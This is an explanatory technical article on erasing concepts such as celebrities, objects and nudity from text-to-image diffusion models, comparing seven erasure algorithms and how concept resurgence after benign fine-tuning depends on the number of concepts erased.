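# How concept resurgence changes with the number of concepts erased from text-to-image diffusion models

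## What concept erasure and concept resurgence are

Concept erasure edits a trained text-to-image model so that it stops generating a chosen thing, such as a particular celebrity's face or a cartoon character. Concept resurgence is the return of that thing after further training on images that do not show it. Developers often want to erase many concepts from the same model, so it matters whether resurgence gets worse as the number grows. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) varied the number of erased concepts for seven erasure algorithms. Resurgence clearly grew with the number for only one algorithm, and erasing more concepts made no noticeable difference for the other six. The MIT team posted a first version in October 2024 and published the article in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

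### From noise to picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps. It starts from pure random noise. At each step a neural network estimates which part of the current picture is noise, the program subtracts some of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner result goes into the next step. After a few dozen rounds an image remains. The network acquires this ability from captioned images: training adds a known amount of noise to each image and scores the network on how well it predicts that noise. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the loss as

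$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert n - \Phi_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ stands for the caption, and $\Phi_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. This is the loss for Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models on which most erasure research runs. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the final result into pixels.

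The prompt enters the network through $c$. A text encoder (CLIP in Stable Diffusion v1.4) turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the text embeddings, roughly one per word. Cross-attention layers inside the network then use these vectors to shape the picture. In each of these layers, one weight matrix turns each word's embedding into a "key" and another turns it into a "value". Every region of the half-finished picture produces a "query", which the layer compares with all the keys. The region then receives an average of the values, weighted towards the words whose keys match best. So if $c$ is the embedding of a celebrity's name and $W$ is the value matrix, the name contributes the vector $Wc$ to the picture. A well-chosen edit to $W$ can change what that name contributes while leaving the contributions of most other words nearly unchanged, and many erasure algorithms modify these matrices.

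Stable Diffusion also exaggerates the effect of the prompt. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and the program combines them as

$$\Phi_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi_\theta(z_t,c) - \Phi_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr), \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

If the two predictions are the same for some name, the bracket is zero and the name has no effect on the picture. Some erasure algorithms train the network towards this result.

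Some image models, such as Stable Diffusion v3.5, have a different structure. For that reason, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) excluded three methods that edit cross-attention from their v3.5 tests in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*. Suriyakumar and colleagues worked with the older v1.4 and v2.1, so it is unclear how far their results apply to newer designs.

### Fine-tuning, and who does it

Fine-tuning continues training, under the same loss, on a smaller and more specialised set of images. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer weights. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, so that the layer uses $W + BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

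People often fine-tune image models to draw a particular subject, such as their own dog, or to use a house style. DreamBooth, a popular method, teaches a model a new subject from a handful of reference photos. Developers also fine-tune their own models, because updating an existing model costs far less than training a new one.

*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes erasure and later adaptation as two operations. The provider first erases a concept from the original weights and releases the result. Users then adapt the released weights on their own data, and the provider has no control over what they do. A user who starts from a supposedly safe model may not know which concepts the provider removed, let alone check whether they are still gone.

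### Why developers erase instead of retraining

An alternative to erasure is to delete the offending images from the training data and retrain the model. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, estimate that this would take roughly 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion v2, or about 17 years on a single GPU, and the next removal request would take just as long. Retraining may also fail to remove the concept fully, since Seo and colleagues note that removal by filtering is often incomplete. Editing the weights is much faster. Li et al. (2026), in *SPEED*, erased 100 concepts in five seconds.

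Concept erasure starts with an erase set of concepts to remove and a retain set of concepts that the model must still be able to generate. Lee and colleagues define success using a recognition model $F$, which identifies the concept in a generated image. Let $G(q)$ be the image that the edited model generates from prompt $q$. Erasure succeeds if $F(G(q)) \neq c$ when $q$ is a prompt for a concept $c$ in the erase set, and $F(G(q)) = c$ when $q$ is a prompt for any other concept $c$.

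This definition doesn't specify what the model should draw in place of the erased concept. Many algorithms redirect the erased concept to a more generic one, called the mapping concept. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) maps celebrities to "a person", so a prompt for Tom Cruise should produce a portrait of no particular person.

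### Jennifer Aniston, three times

Suriyakumar and colleagues open their study with three images generated from the prompt "A portrait of Jennifer Aniston". Stable Diffusion v1.4 produces a recognisable portrait of her. It no longer does so after an erasure algorithm called MACE removes her from the model, but her likeness returns when the researchers fine-tune the edited model on other celebrities.

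The fine-tuning set for their celebrity experiments held 250 generated images, 25 for each of ten people, including Henry Cavill, Kristen Stewart and Jimmy Carter. None of the ten was on any list of erased names. Because the new data included no pictures of Aniston, the information the model needed to draw her face must have survived the erasure in its weights.

Three images are weak evidence, but resurgence also appeared in a larger test. When the researchers erased 100 celebrities with the same algorithm, a face classifier recognised the erased person in about 4% of images before fine-tuning and 39% afterwards. Even after fine-tuning, most prompts for an erased celebrity still failed to bring the person back with this algorithm.

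### What counts as resurgence

An erased concept can turn up in a model's output for several reasons, and only some of them involve fine-tuning. The simplest is that the erasure never worked. In the same experiment with 100 celebrities, the algorithm SDD left the erased person recognisable in 56% of images before any fine-tuning took place. Another algorithm, SalUn, left erased objects recognisable 83% of the time, and fine-tuning then raised the figure to 91%. Anyone who saw only the 91% might take it for severe resurgence, when nearly all of it was there from the start. (Both starting figures are averages over three random seeds, with a wide spread.)

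Erasure can also fail by doing too much damage to the model. When SDD was used to erase unsafe content, the model could no longer generate any usable images. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat an erasure that badly damages performance on the retain set as failed, with no resurgence to measure. They rightly point out that a model that outputs only random noise would otherwise get a perfect score for forgetting.

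Concept resurgence occurs when a concept has been fully or mostly erased from a model, but prompts for it start to produce it again after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on ordinary images not chosen to bring anything back. In these experiments, the images are "unrelated" to the erased concepts only in a limited sense. They come from the same domain, such as other celebrities after a celebrity erasure or other objects after an object erasure, but were not picked for their resemblance to the erased concepts. Other groups have reported the same effect, including George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) in *The Illusion of Unlearning* and, more recently, Li and colleagues.

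In the cases above, the user asks for the erased concept by name. Suriyakumar and colleagues also describe incidental resurgence, where the erased concept appears in response to a prompt for something else. They erased several objects, including automobiles, but kept airplanes. After fine-tuning, a prompt for an airplane sometimes produced an automobile. They counted only cases in which the model had not made the same mistake before fine-tuning, and found them with four of the seven algorithms. These cases made up under 1% of 2,000 prompts in every setting they tried. Incidental resurgence is harder for a provider to prevent, because blocking prompts that contain the erased word would not stop it.

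Finally, someone may deliberately try to recover an erased concept. Defending against such attacks is a security problem, studied separately from resurgence through ordinary use.

### All at once or one after another

A developer can remove many concepts from a model in two ways. Joint erasure removes them all from the original model in one operation. Sequential erasure removes them one at a time, starting each step from the model that the previous step produced. Wu and colleagues write this as $W^{(i)} = W^{(i-1)} + \Delta_i$, where $W^{(i)}$ is the weights after step $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the change made in that step.

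Sequential and joint erasure can give very different models from the same list. Lee and colleagues used both methods to erase twelve artistic styles and, separately, twelve objects. Under sequential erasure the targets stayed erased, but after only a few requests the model could also no longer draw concepts that were not on the list. Joint erasure did much less damage. The researchers attribute the difference to how far the weights move from their original values. That distance grew sharply with every sequential request but stayed nearly constant under joint erasure as the list got longer. However, joint erasure requires erasing the whole list again from the original weights for each new request.

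Sequential erasure can also bring concepts back without any action by users, because each later erasure changes the model again and may undo an earlier one. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HyperErase*, report results showing both this effect and the damage that Lee and colleagues saw. They erased fourteen concepts, including nudity, and ran a detector that counts exposed body parts in the generated images. The count was 621 for the unedited model. With an older algorithm, it fell to 204 when the concepts were erased jointly and to zero when they were erased in sequence, starting with nudity. The zero does not show successful erasure, because the sequence had ruined the model. FID, a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, rose from 18 to 199. The researchers' own method trains a second network to generate the erasing weights for each prompt. The count was 359 when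 that network learned all fourteen concepts together and 666 when it learned them in sequence, starting with nudity. The images were fine in that last case, and the thirteen later erasures seem to have completely cancelled the first.

Suriyakumar and colleagues erased their concepts jointly and then fine-tuned the model, so their result on the number of concepts applies to the size of a single joint erasure. It does not show what happens to a model after a hundred separate erasures.

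### Why the lists are long

Few providers would have only one concept to erase. Lu et al. (2024), in *MACE*, gave protecting celebrities' portrait rights, respecting artists' copyright and preventing explicit content as reasons for erasing concepts in bulk, and designed their algorithm to erase up to 100 at a time. Each celebrity and each artist is a separate concept, so the list can grow quickly. The European Union's data protection regulation also includes a "right to be forgotten", and Wu and colleagues expect providers to face a steady stream of such obligations and takedown demands. Removing someone's photographs from a model's training history is a different task from erasing the person as a concept. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) deals with the first, narrower task, in which the model is supposed to keep the concept. A celebrity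 who does not want a model to produce her face at all needs concept erasure.

The lists of concepts erased in research have grown accordingly. Seo and colleagues erased 2,072 concepts at once (949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 fictional characters), and they describe earlier methods as limited to a few hundred. The largest celebrity list in Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments has 100 names.

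Erasing more concepts leads to more returns even if the rate of resurgence stays the same. Suppose one in fifty erased concepts comes back after fine-tuning. A provider that erased 100 concepts would see two return, and a provider that erased 2,000 would see forty. The number would rise further if the rate also grew, meaning that each concept became more likely to return because more were erased with it.

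## How seven erasure algorithms handle many concepts at once

How an erasure algorithm handles a list of concepts may affect whether concepts from longer lists are more likely to return. The seven algorithms that Suriyakumar and colleagues compared date from 2023 and 2024, and newer methods still build on them or use them as baselines. ESD, SDD, SalUn, Scissorhands (SHS) and EraseDiff train the network by gradient descent. UCE makes a closed-form edit, computing new weights directly from a formula without training. MACE uses both formulas and training. In all seven, the N names on the list must share something, such as a limited number of training steps or a single weight matrix.

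### ESD

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the name of a concept and no images of it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from a formula for the model they would like to have:

$$P_\theta(z) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(z)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid z)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones, and $P(c \mid z)$ for the probability that image $z$ shows concept $c$. Dividing by this probability makes images that look like the concept rarer, and $\eta$ sets how much rarer. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid z)$ with $P(z \mid c)P(c)/P(z)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

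$$\nabla \log P_\theta(z) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(z) - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(z \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(z)\bigr).$$

A diffusion model's noise predictions estimate these gradients, up to a scaling factor. Substituting them gives the value that the edited model should predict when the prompt is $c$:

$$\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl(\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,c) - \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr).$$

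The bracket is the same difference that Stable Diffusion multiplies by $\alpha$ to strengthen a prompt, except that ESD subtracts it.

In each training step, the model being edited generates a partly denoised picture from the name. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that picture, first with the name as prompt and then with an empty prompt. The program combines the two predictions into the target above, and a gradient step moves the edited model's prediction towards that target.

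If this works perfectly and the prediction for an empty prompt doesn't change, normal image generation now uses $\Phi(z_t,\varnothing) - \alpha\eta d$, where $d$ is the bracket, so typing a celebrity's name pushes the picture away from that celebrity's face. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe ESD as matching the prediction for the name to the unconditional one. That would be true if $\eta = 0$, but ESD normally uses $\eta = 1$, which aims past the unconditional prediction. Larger values of $\eta$ erase more of the concept but also do more damage to other images. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss of classification accuracy on images of ordinary objects rose from 7% to 34%.

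ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the concept's name being in the prompt, and it suits erasing artists and celebrities. ESD-u trains all the other layers and suits erasing content such as nudity, which can appear unprompted. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also changed other artists' styles, while ESD-x mostly left them unchanged. Suriyakumar and colleagues worked mainly with the cross-attention layers.

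The original paper presents ESD as a way to remove a single concept using 1,000 training steps, each on one picture. Its formula has only one concept term, $c$, so anyone erasing 100 names has to decide how to feed them in. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) faced this choice in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, where they used ESD as a baseline for erasing artists. Giving each artist 1,000 steps in turn damaged the model too much, so they fixed the total at 1,000 steps and sampled names at random during training.

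Under that schedule, each name gets an average of $1000/N$ training steps, which is 200 for five names, 100 for ten and 10 for a hundred. Because names are sampled randomly, a few in a list of 100 would get four steps or fewer and a few others sixteen or more. ESD-x still erased styles strongly as the lists grew, so a few steps per name were apparently enough to suppress the output.

Wu and colleagues use a different schedule. They erase concepts in sequence and train ESD-x for 200 steps on each new concept, at ten times the original learning rate, so the total number of steps grows with $N$. Erasing 100 names with ESD can therefore mean 1,000 small steps or 20,000 larger ones.

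ESD is the one algorithm for which Suriyakumar and colleagues found that resurgence clearly grew with the number of concepts. Their training details specify 1,000 steps for the fine-tuning that follows erasure but give no step count for ESD itself. If they kept ESD's total fixed, erasing more names also meant less training per name, and their experiment cannot separate the effect of one from the other.

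### SDD

SDD, or safe self-distillation diffusion, has a simpler target. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train the model to make the same prediction for the name as for an empty prompt:

$$L_{\text{SDD}} = \bigl\lVert \Phi_\theta(z_t, c) - \mathrm{sg}\bigl[\Phi_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr] \bigr\rVert^2.$$

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that the program treats the second prediction as a constant during the step. The gradient then changes how the network responds to the name, instead of moving the empty-prompt prediction towards the concept. If the loss reaches zero, the name has no effect on the picture. The target is the same as ESD's with $\eta = 0$, except that both predictions come from the model being trained instead of a frozen original. SDD trains only the cross-attention layers.

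It also keeps a second copy of the model, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the trained ones. After every step the program sets

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta, \qquad m = 0.999.$$

The averaged copy generates the training pictures, and SDD returns it as the final model. It loses the concept more slowly than the model being trained, so it keeps producing recognisable examples to train on. Kim and colleagues found that it also keeps image quality better. However, the returned model lags behind the one being trained. With $m = 0.999$, the original weights still make up 50% of the average after 700 steps and 22% after 1,500, the default length.

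Unlike ESD, SDD came with a procedure for erasing many concepts. Kim and colleagues argue that ESD's approach is poorly suited to lists because the directions it subtracts for different concepts can cancel each other out. They instead join all the names with commas into one prompt and use it as $c$ in the loss. Each step trains the model's response to this full prompt on a picture $z_t$ generated from only one of the names. They expect cross-attention to match the picture to the right name.

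In their test, SDD and ESD-x (with $\eta = 3$) erased nudity less thoroughly when it was one of 20 kinds of harmful content to remove than when it was the only target. They measured how often prompts such as "Japan body" produced nudity, which happened 74% of the time with the original model. SDD reduced the rate to 1.7% when nudity was the only target and to 12.6% when it was one of the 20. For ESD-x, the rates were 14% and 47%.

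The names of 100 celebrities would not fit in a joined prompt, because Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 100 full names with commas come to about 300 or more. In their artist experiments, Gandikota and colleagues sampled names at random for SDD, as they had for ESD, and stopped after 700 steps, which averages seven steps per name for a list of 100. They chose the shorter run because SDD can overtrain and start producing geometric patterns or plain backgrounds, but Kim and colleagues say that removing more concepts generally takes more steps. SDD's erasure weakened with longer lists in the artist experiments, and the short run may be partly responsible.

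### UCE

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) has no training steps to divide up. It treats erasure as a least-squares problem about the matrices that turn word embeddings into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices, $E$ the erase set and $P$ the retain set. Each erased concept has an embedding $c_i$ and a target output $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$, where $c_i^*$ is the embedding of its mapping concept, such as "art" for an artist. UCE looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

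$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2.$$

The left-hand sum is small when the erased names produce the output of their mapping concepts. The right-hand sum is small when the retained names produce the same output as before. To write the solution briefly, let $S_E$ be the sum of $cc^T$ over all erased embeddings $c$, and let $S_P$ be the same sum over the retained ones. Let $T_E$ be the sum of $v_i^* c_i^T$ over the erased concepts, which pairs each name with its target. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero and collecting the terms that contain $W$ gives

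$$W\,(S_E + S_P) = T_E + W^{\text{old}} S_P,$$

and multiplying by an inverse yields the answer:

$$W = \bigl(T_E + W^{\text{old}} S_P\bigr)\bigl(S_E + S_P\bigr)^{-1}.$$

The program repeats this calculation for the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, which takes less than a minute. If a name has several tokens, the program matches the last token of the name to the last token of the mapping concept.

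A longer list adds terms to the sums, but the matrix to invert stays $d \times d$, where $d$ is the length of an embedding (768 in Stable Diffusion v1.4). The inverse exists only if the embeddings span all $d$ dimensions, and 100 erased names with 100 retained ones can span at most 200. Gandikota and colleagues fix this by adding $d$ more preservation terms, one along each coordinate axis. These terms add $\lambda W^{\text{old}}$ inside the left bracket of the formula and $\lambda I$ inside the right one, where $\lambda$ is their weight and $I$ is the identity matrix.

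These extra terms also hold back the erasure a little. With one erased name $c$, no retain set and target $v^*$, the formula reduces to

$$Wc = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2 v^* + \lambda W^{\text{old}}c}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lambda}.$$

A fraction $\lambda/(\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lambda)$ of the old output remains. Wu and colleagues run UCE with $\lambda = 0.5$, which would leave a third of the old output for an embedding of length 1, but only 0.5% for an embedding of length 10.

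*Unified Concept Editing* (UCE) generalises an earlier editing method, TIME, which had no retain set and protected other concepts only through the $\lambda$ terms. Later researchers have extended UCE. *Empty SPACE* (2026), for example, repeats a closed-form update of this kind until many entries of the edited matrix are zero.

### A UCE example in two dimensions

A small example shows how erased and retained names compete. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and $W^{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, so each word's output initially equals its embedding. The model should forget Celebrity A, whose embedding is $a = (1, 0)$, and retain another celebrity, whose embedding is $p = (0, 1)$. The mapping concept, "a person", has the embedding $g = (0.5, 0.5)$. The two names' embeddings already span the plane, so the $\lambda$ terms are unnecessary.

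To erase A alone, UCE computes $aa^T + pp^T$, which is the identity matrix, and then

$$W = ga^T + pp^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix sends $a$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $p$ to $(0, 1)$, as intended, but it also changes the outputs for names on neither list. For example, Celebrity B's embedding, $b = (1, 1)$, used to map to $(1, 1)$ and now maps to $(0.5, 1.5)$.

Now erase B as well, with the same target $g$. Since $b = a + p$, any matrix has to send $b$ to the sum of what it sends $a$ and $p$ to. If A and the retained celebrity both hit their targets, B lands on $g + p$ when it should land on $g$. No matrix can satisfy all three, and UCE settles for the smallest total squared error. The matrix to invert is now

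$$aa^T + bb^T + pp^T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{with inverse}\quad \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the edited weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} \cdot \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of the three names now misses its target by one third. The retained celebrity has lost a third of her output, and neither erased celebrity quite becomes "a person". A developer can protect the retained celebrity by counting her term twice, but this makes the erasure worse:

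| Name | Target | Erase A only | Erase A and B | Erase A and B, retained name counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (erased) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.17) | (0.5, 0.1) |
| B (erased second) | (0.5, 0.5) | not on the list | (0.5, 0.83) | (0.5, 0.9) |
| Retained celebrity | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.67) | (0, 0.8) |

Three names will rarely conflict this badly in 768 dimensions. But names of similar people have overlapping embeddings, and with the $d$ extra preservation terms, a real UCE edit always has more targets than dimensions. Adding names to the erase set increases the conflict between targets.

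### MACE

Lu et al. designed MACE to address a weakness in editing only a concept's name. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in the prompt "a photo of Tom Cruise", the embeddings of "photo" and the end-of-prompt marker also carry some information about Tom Cruise. When the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the end marker, the model still drew a puppy.

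MACE therefore begins with the surrounding words. It takes prompts that contain the name, swaps the name for its mapping concept, and compares the embeddings of the other words before and after the swap. If $e_i$ is the embedding of a surrounding word in the original prompt and $e_i^g$ is its embedding after the swap, MACE minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W' e_i - W e_i^g \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j \lVert W' e_j^p - W e_j^p \rVert^2,$$

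where the $e_j^p$ are embeddings to preserve, by default from a large collection of ordinary image captions. The form is the same as UCE's, and so is the solution. The difference is that UCE redirects the name, and this step redirects its neighbours and leaves the name's own keys alone. It erases little by itself. In a test with 100 celebrities, a face classifier still recognised the erased person in 68% of images.

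Next, MACE trains a separate LoRA module for each name. The original model generates eight pictures of the celebrity, and a segmentation program outlines the person in each one. Training then reduces the attention that the outlined region pays to the name:

$$\min \sum_{i}\sum_{l} \lVert A^{i}_{t,l} \odot M \rVert^2.$$

$A^{i}_{t,l}$ is the attention map for token $i$ of the name in layer $l$ at step $t$, and $M$ is a mask equal to 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. Each module has rank 1, the smallest possible, and trains for 50 steps.

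Most of these steps use images with little noise left. Early in generation, the model forms a vague face that could become anyone, and changing its behaviour at that stage could degrade its images of every celebrity with the same first name. For example, Lu et al. wanted to erase Bill Clinton while keeping the model able to generate Bill Murray.

The last step merges the $N$ modules into one set of weights. A simple weighted sum works badly, because the modules interfere with one another. MACE instead records what each module does to the embeddings for its own concept and solves for one matrix that imitates all of them:

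$$\min_{W^*} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} \lVert W^* e_{ij} - (W' + \Delta W_i)e_{ij} \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \lVert W^* e_j^p - W e_j^p \rVert^2.$$

Here $\Delta W_i$ is the change made by module $i$, and $e_{ij}$ are the embeddings for concept $i$. Without the focus on cleaner pictures, switching from the weighted sum to this formula raised accuracy on 100 retained celebrities from 32% to 62%, but accuracy on erased celebrities also rose, from 0.1% to 19%. Adding the focus on cleaner pictures improved both figures, raising accuracy on retained celebrities to 85% and lowering it on erased ones to 4%.

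Every name gets its own 50 steps no matter how long the list is, so 100 names take 5,000 steps and 800 generated pictures. Names compete only in the closed-form steps, as in UCE. Lu et al. adjusted for this by hand, setting the weight on preserving the retained celebrities to 0.8 when they erased one name, 5 for five names, 8 for ten and 20 for a hundred. Counting the retained celebrity twice in the two-dimensional example had the same purpose. Suriyakumar et al. took their celebrity-erasure hyperparameters from Lu et al., so their MACE runs probably differed in more than the number of names.

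The two papers disagree about which weights MACE changes. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that it also fine-tunes the rest of the model, but Lu et al. write that it changes only the key and value matrices in cross-attention. Lu et al. are more likely to be right because they introduced the method.

The hybrid design also has practical drawbacks. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline but not MACE, on the grounds that training a module for each concept takes a lot of compute and that MACE works only on diffusion models. UCE works on any model that has linear key and value matrices in cross-attention.

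### SalUn and Scissorhands

SalUn and Scissorhands come from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data. Both start from a forgetting set of images, which shows the concepts to erase, and a remaining set, which shows what to keep. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tried several older unlearning methods on a small image generator to make it forget airplanes. Some also ruined its pictures of cars, birds and horses, and others left the airplanes in place. SalUn therefore finds the weights that matter most for the forgetting set and changes only those.

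SalUn (short for "saliency unlearning") computes the gradient of a loss on the forgetting set with respect to every weight in the network. A large gradient means that a small change to the weight has a large effect on how the model handles those images. A mask $m$ then marks each weight whose gradient exceeds a threshold with 1 and every other weight with 0. The edited weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + m \odot \Delta\theta,$$

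where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so training can change only the marked weights. During training, the model learns to respond to a prompt for an erased concept as if it were a prompt for something else. An ordinary diffusion loss on the remaining set protects the other concepts.

Scissorhands, by Jing Wu and Mehrtash Harandi, works like SalUn but measures a weight's importance differently. Its "connection sensitivity" estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were removed, which is roughly the gradient multiplied by the weight. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 ranks above a weight of 2 with a gradient of 1 in SalUn, but below it in Scissorhands. Scissorhands also resets the selected weights to random values before training them, whereas SalUn starts from their old values.

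Both algorithms pool the images for all $N$ concepts, compute one set of importance scores for the pool, and select one set of weights. If they always select the same fraction of the network, the number of selected weights doesn't grow with $N$. Pooling can also hide important weights. For example, a weight with a gradient of +3 for one celebrity and −3 for another is important for both, but its average gradient is zero, so the mask leaves it out.

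Fan and colleagues tested five older unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that good results when forgetting 10% of the training data did not always carry over to 50%. Because the experiment tested forgetting individual training images in a classifier, it is weak evidence about erasing 100 celebrities from an image generator.

### EraseDiff

Most methods that train on both erased and retained concepts add the two losses together, and a large gain on one can make up for a loss on the other. EraseDiff, which Wu and Harandi developed with two colleagues, arranges them in two levels. In its general form, the problem is

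$$\min_\theta L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\phi} L_{\text{erase}}(\phi).$$

The inner problem looks for weights $\phi$ that erase the concepts as well as possible. Among these, the outer problem picks the weights that best preserve everything else. The network is too large to solve the inner problem exactly, so the algorithm takes a limited number of gradient steps on the erasure loss and then corrects the weights using the retained images. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the intended result as similar to that of ESD and SDD, in which the erased concept's name no longer influences the generated image.

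The algorithm again pools the listed names, this time inside $L_{\text{erase}}$. If that loss is an average over the pool, each of 100 equally represented names has 1% of the weight, so a model that has erased 99 names perfectly and left one untouched has nearly as low a loss as one that has erased them all. SalUn and Scissorhands can likewise reach a low average loss while barely affecting a few names.

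The seven algorithms also differ in how they protect the retain set. ESD and SDD have no loss term for it and rely on making small updates, changing only some layers and, for SDD, using the averaged copy. The other five include retained concepts in the calculation.

| Method | Type of edit | Weights changed | How $N$ concepts enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Fine-tuning | Cross-attention (ESD-x) or all other layers (ESD-u) | No rule in the original method. With random sampling and a fixed total, each name gets about 1,000/$N$ steps |
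| SDD | Fine-tuning | Cross-attention | All names in one prompt, with each picture generated from a single name. Random sampling for long lists |
| UCE | Closed-form | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | $N$ terms in one least-squares problem |
| MACE | Hybrid | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | One LoRA module per name, with 50 steps each, then a closed-form merger |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning of selected weights | Weights with the largest gradients on the forgetting set | One pool of images and one mask for all names |
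| SHS | Fine-tuning of selected weights | Weights with the highest connection sensitivity, reset before training | One pool of images and one selection for all names |
| EraseDiff | Two-level fine-tuning | Not fixed by the method's objective | One pooled erasure loss in the inner problem |

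## How resurgence is measured as the number of erased concepts grows

To find out whether longer lists lead to more resurgence, researchers erase lists of different lengths with the same algorithm and then give every edited model the same fine-tuning. For each list, the experiment has five steps:

1. Erase the $N$ concepts from the original model.
2. Generate images of the erased concepts from fixed prompts and random seeds.
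3. Run a classifier on the images and record how often it recognises the erased concept.
4. Fine-tune the edited model on images of other things.
5. Generate images from the same prompts and seeds again, and run the same classifier.

A seed fixes the random noise from which an image starts. If the prompt and seed stay the same, any difference between the two images comes from the change in the weights.

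The score in steps 3 and 5 is the erased-concept accuracy. For $M$ images $x_1, \dots, x_M$ generated from prompts for a concept $c$, it is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y(x_i) = c\},$$

where $\hat y(x_i)$ is the classifier's top label for image $x_i$, and the term in the sum is 1 if that label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. Retained-concept accuracy uses the same formula for concepts that the model should still be able to draw.

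### The lists

Suriyakumar and colleagues took their celebrity test from Lu et al., who chose 200 celebrities that Stable Diffusion v1.4 draws recognisably and split them into 100 to erase and 100 to retain. The test has four erase lists, and the retained hundred are the same for all of them. Lu et al. set it up as follows:

| Names erased | Who | Mapping concept | Images per erased name | Images of erased names in total |
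|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Melania Trump | "a woman" | 250 | 250 |
| 5 | Adam Driver to Andrew Garfield | "a person" | 50 | 250 |
| 10 | Adam Driver to Anne Hathaway | "a person" | 25 | 250 |
| 100 | The whole erasure group | "a person" | 25 | 2,500 |

The list of 100 names contains the list of ten, which contains the list of five. Melania Trump is only on the list of 100, and she has a different mapping concept when she is the only target. A change in resurgence between erasing one name and erasing five could therefore come from the person or the mapping concept instead of the number of names. The names are in alphabetical order by first name, so the list of ten includes Anna Faris, Anna Kendrick and Anne Hathaway. Names this similar may be harder to erase cleanly than ten names picked at random.

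Suriyakumar and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds, but the people on each list were the same for every seed. The spread between seeds therefore doesn't show how much a result depends on who is on the list. For example, the one-name list contains only Melania Trump, so the result for that list depends on how the model handles her.

The object lists are much shorter, ranging from one object (automobile, ship or bird) to five (those three plus cat and truck). The objects come from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten classes. The study also covers copyrighted characters and unsafe content, but it varies the number of concepts only for celebrities and objects. Its first version left out artistic styles because style is partly subjective, applies to the whole image, and is hard to quantify.

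### The fine-tuning

For most algorithms, the fine-tuning consists of 1,000 LoRA steps. The 250 celebrity pictures come from five prompts, for a portrait, a sketch, an oil painting, an official photo and a picture at a public event. Lu et al. use the same five prompts to test whether the model can still generate an erased celebrity. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to produce a recognisable celebrity when the prompt is "a portrait of" followed by a name, and the test then uses the same wording with an erased celebrity's name. Users who fine-tune with other captions might see less resurgence.

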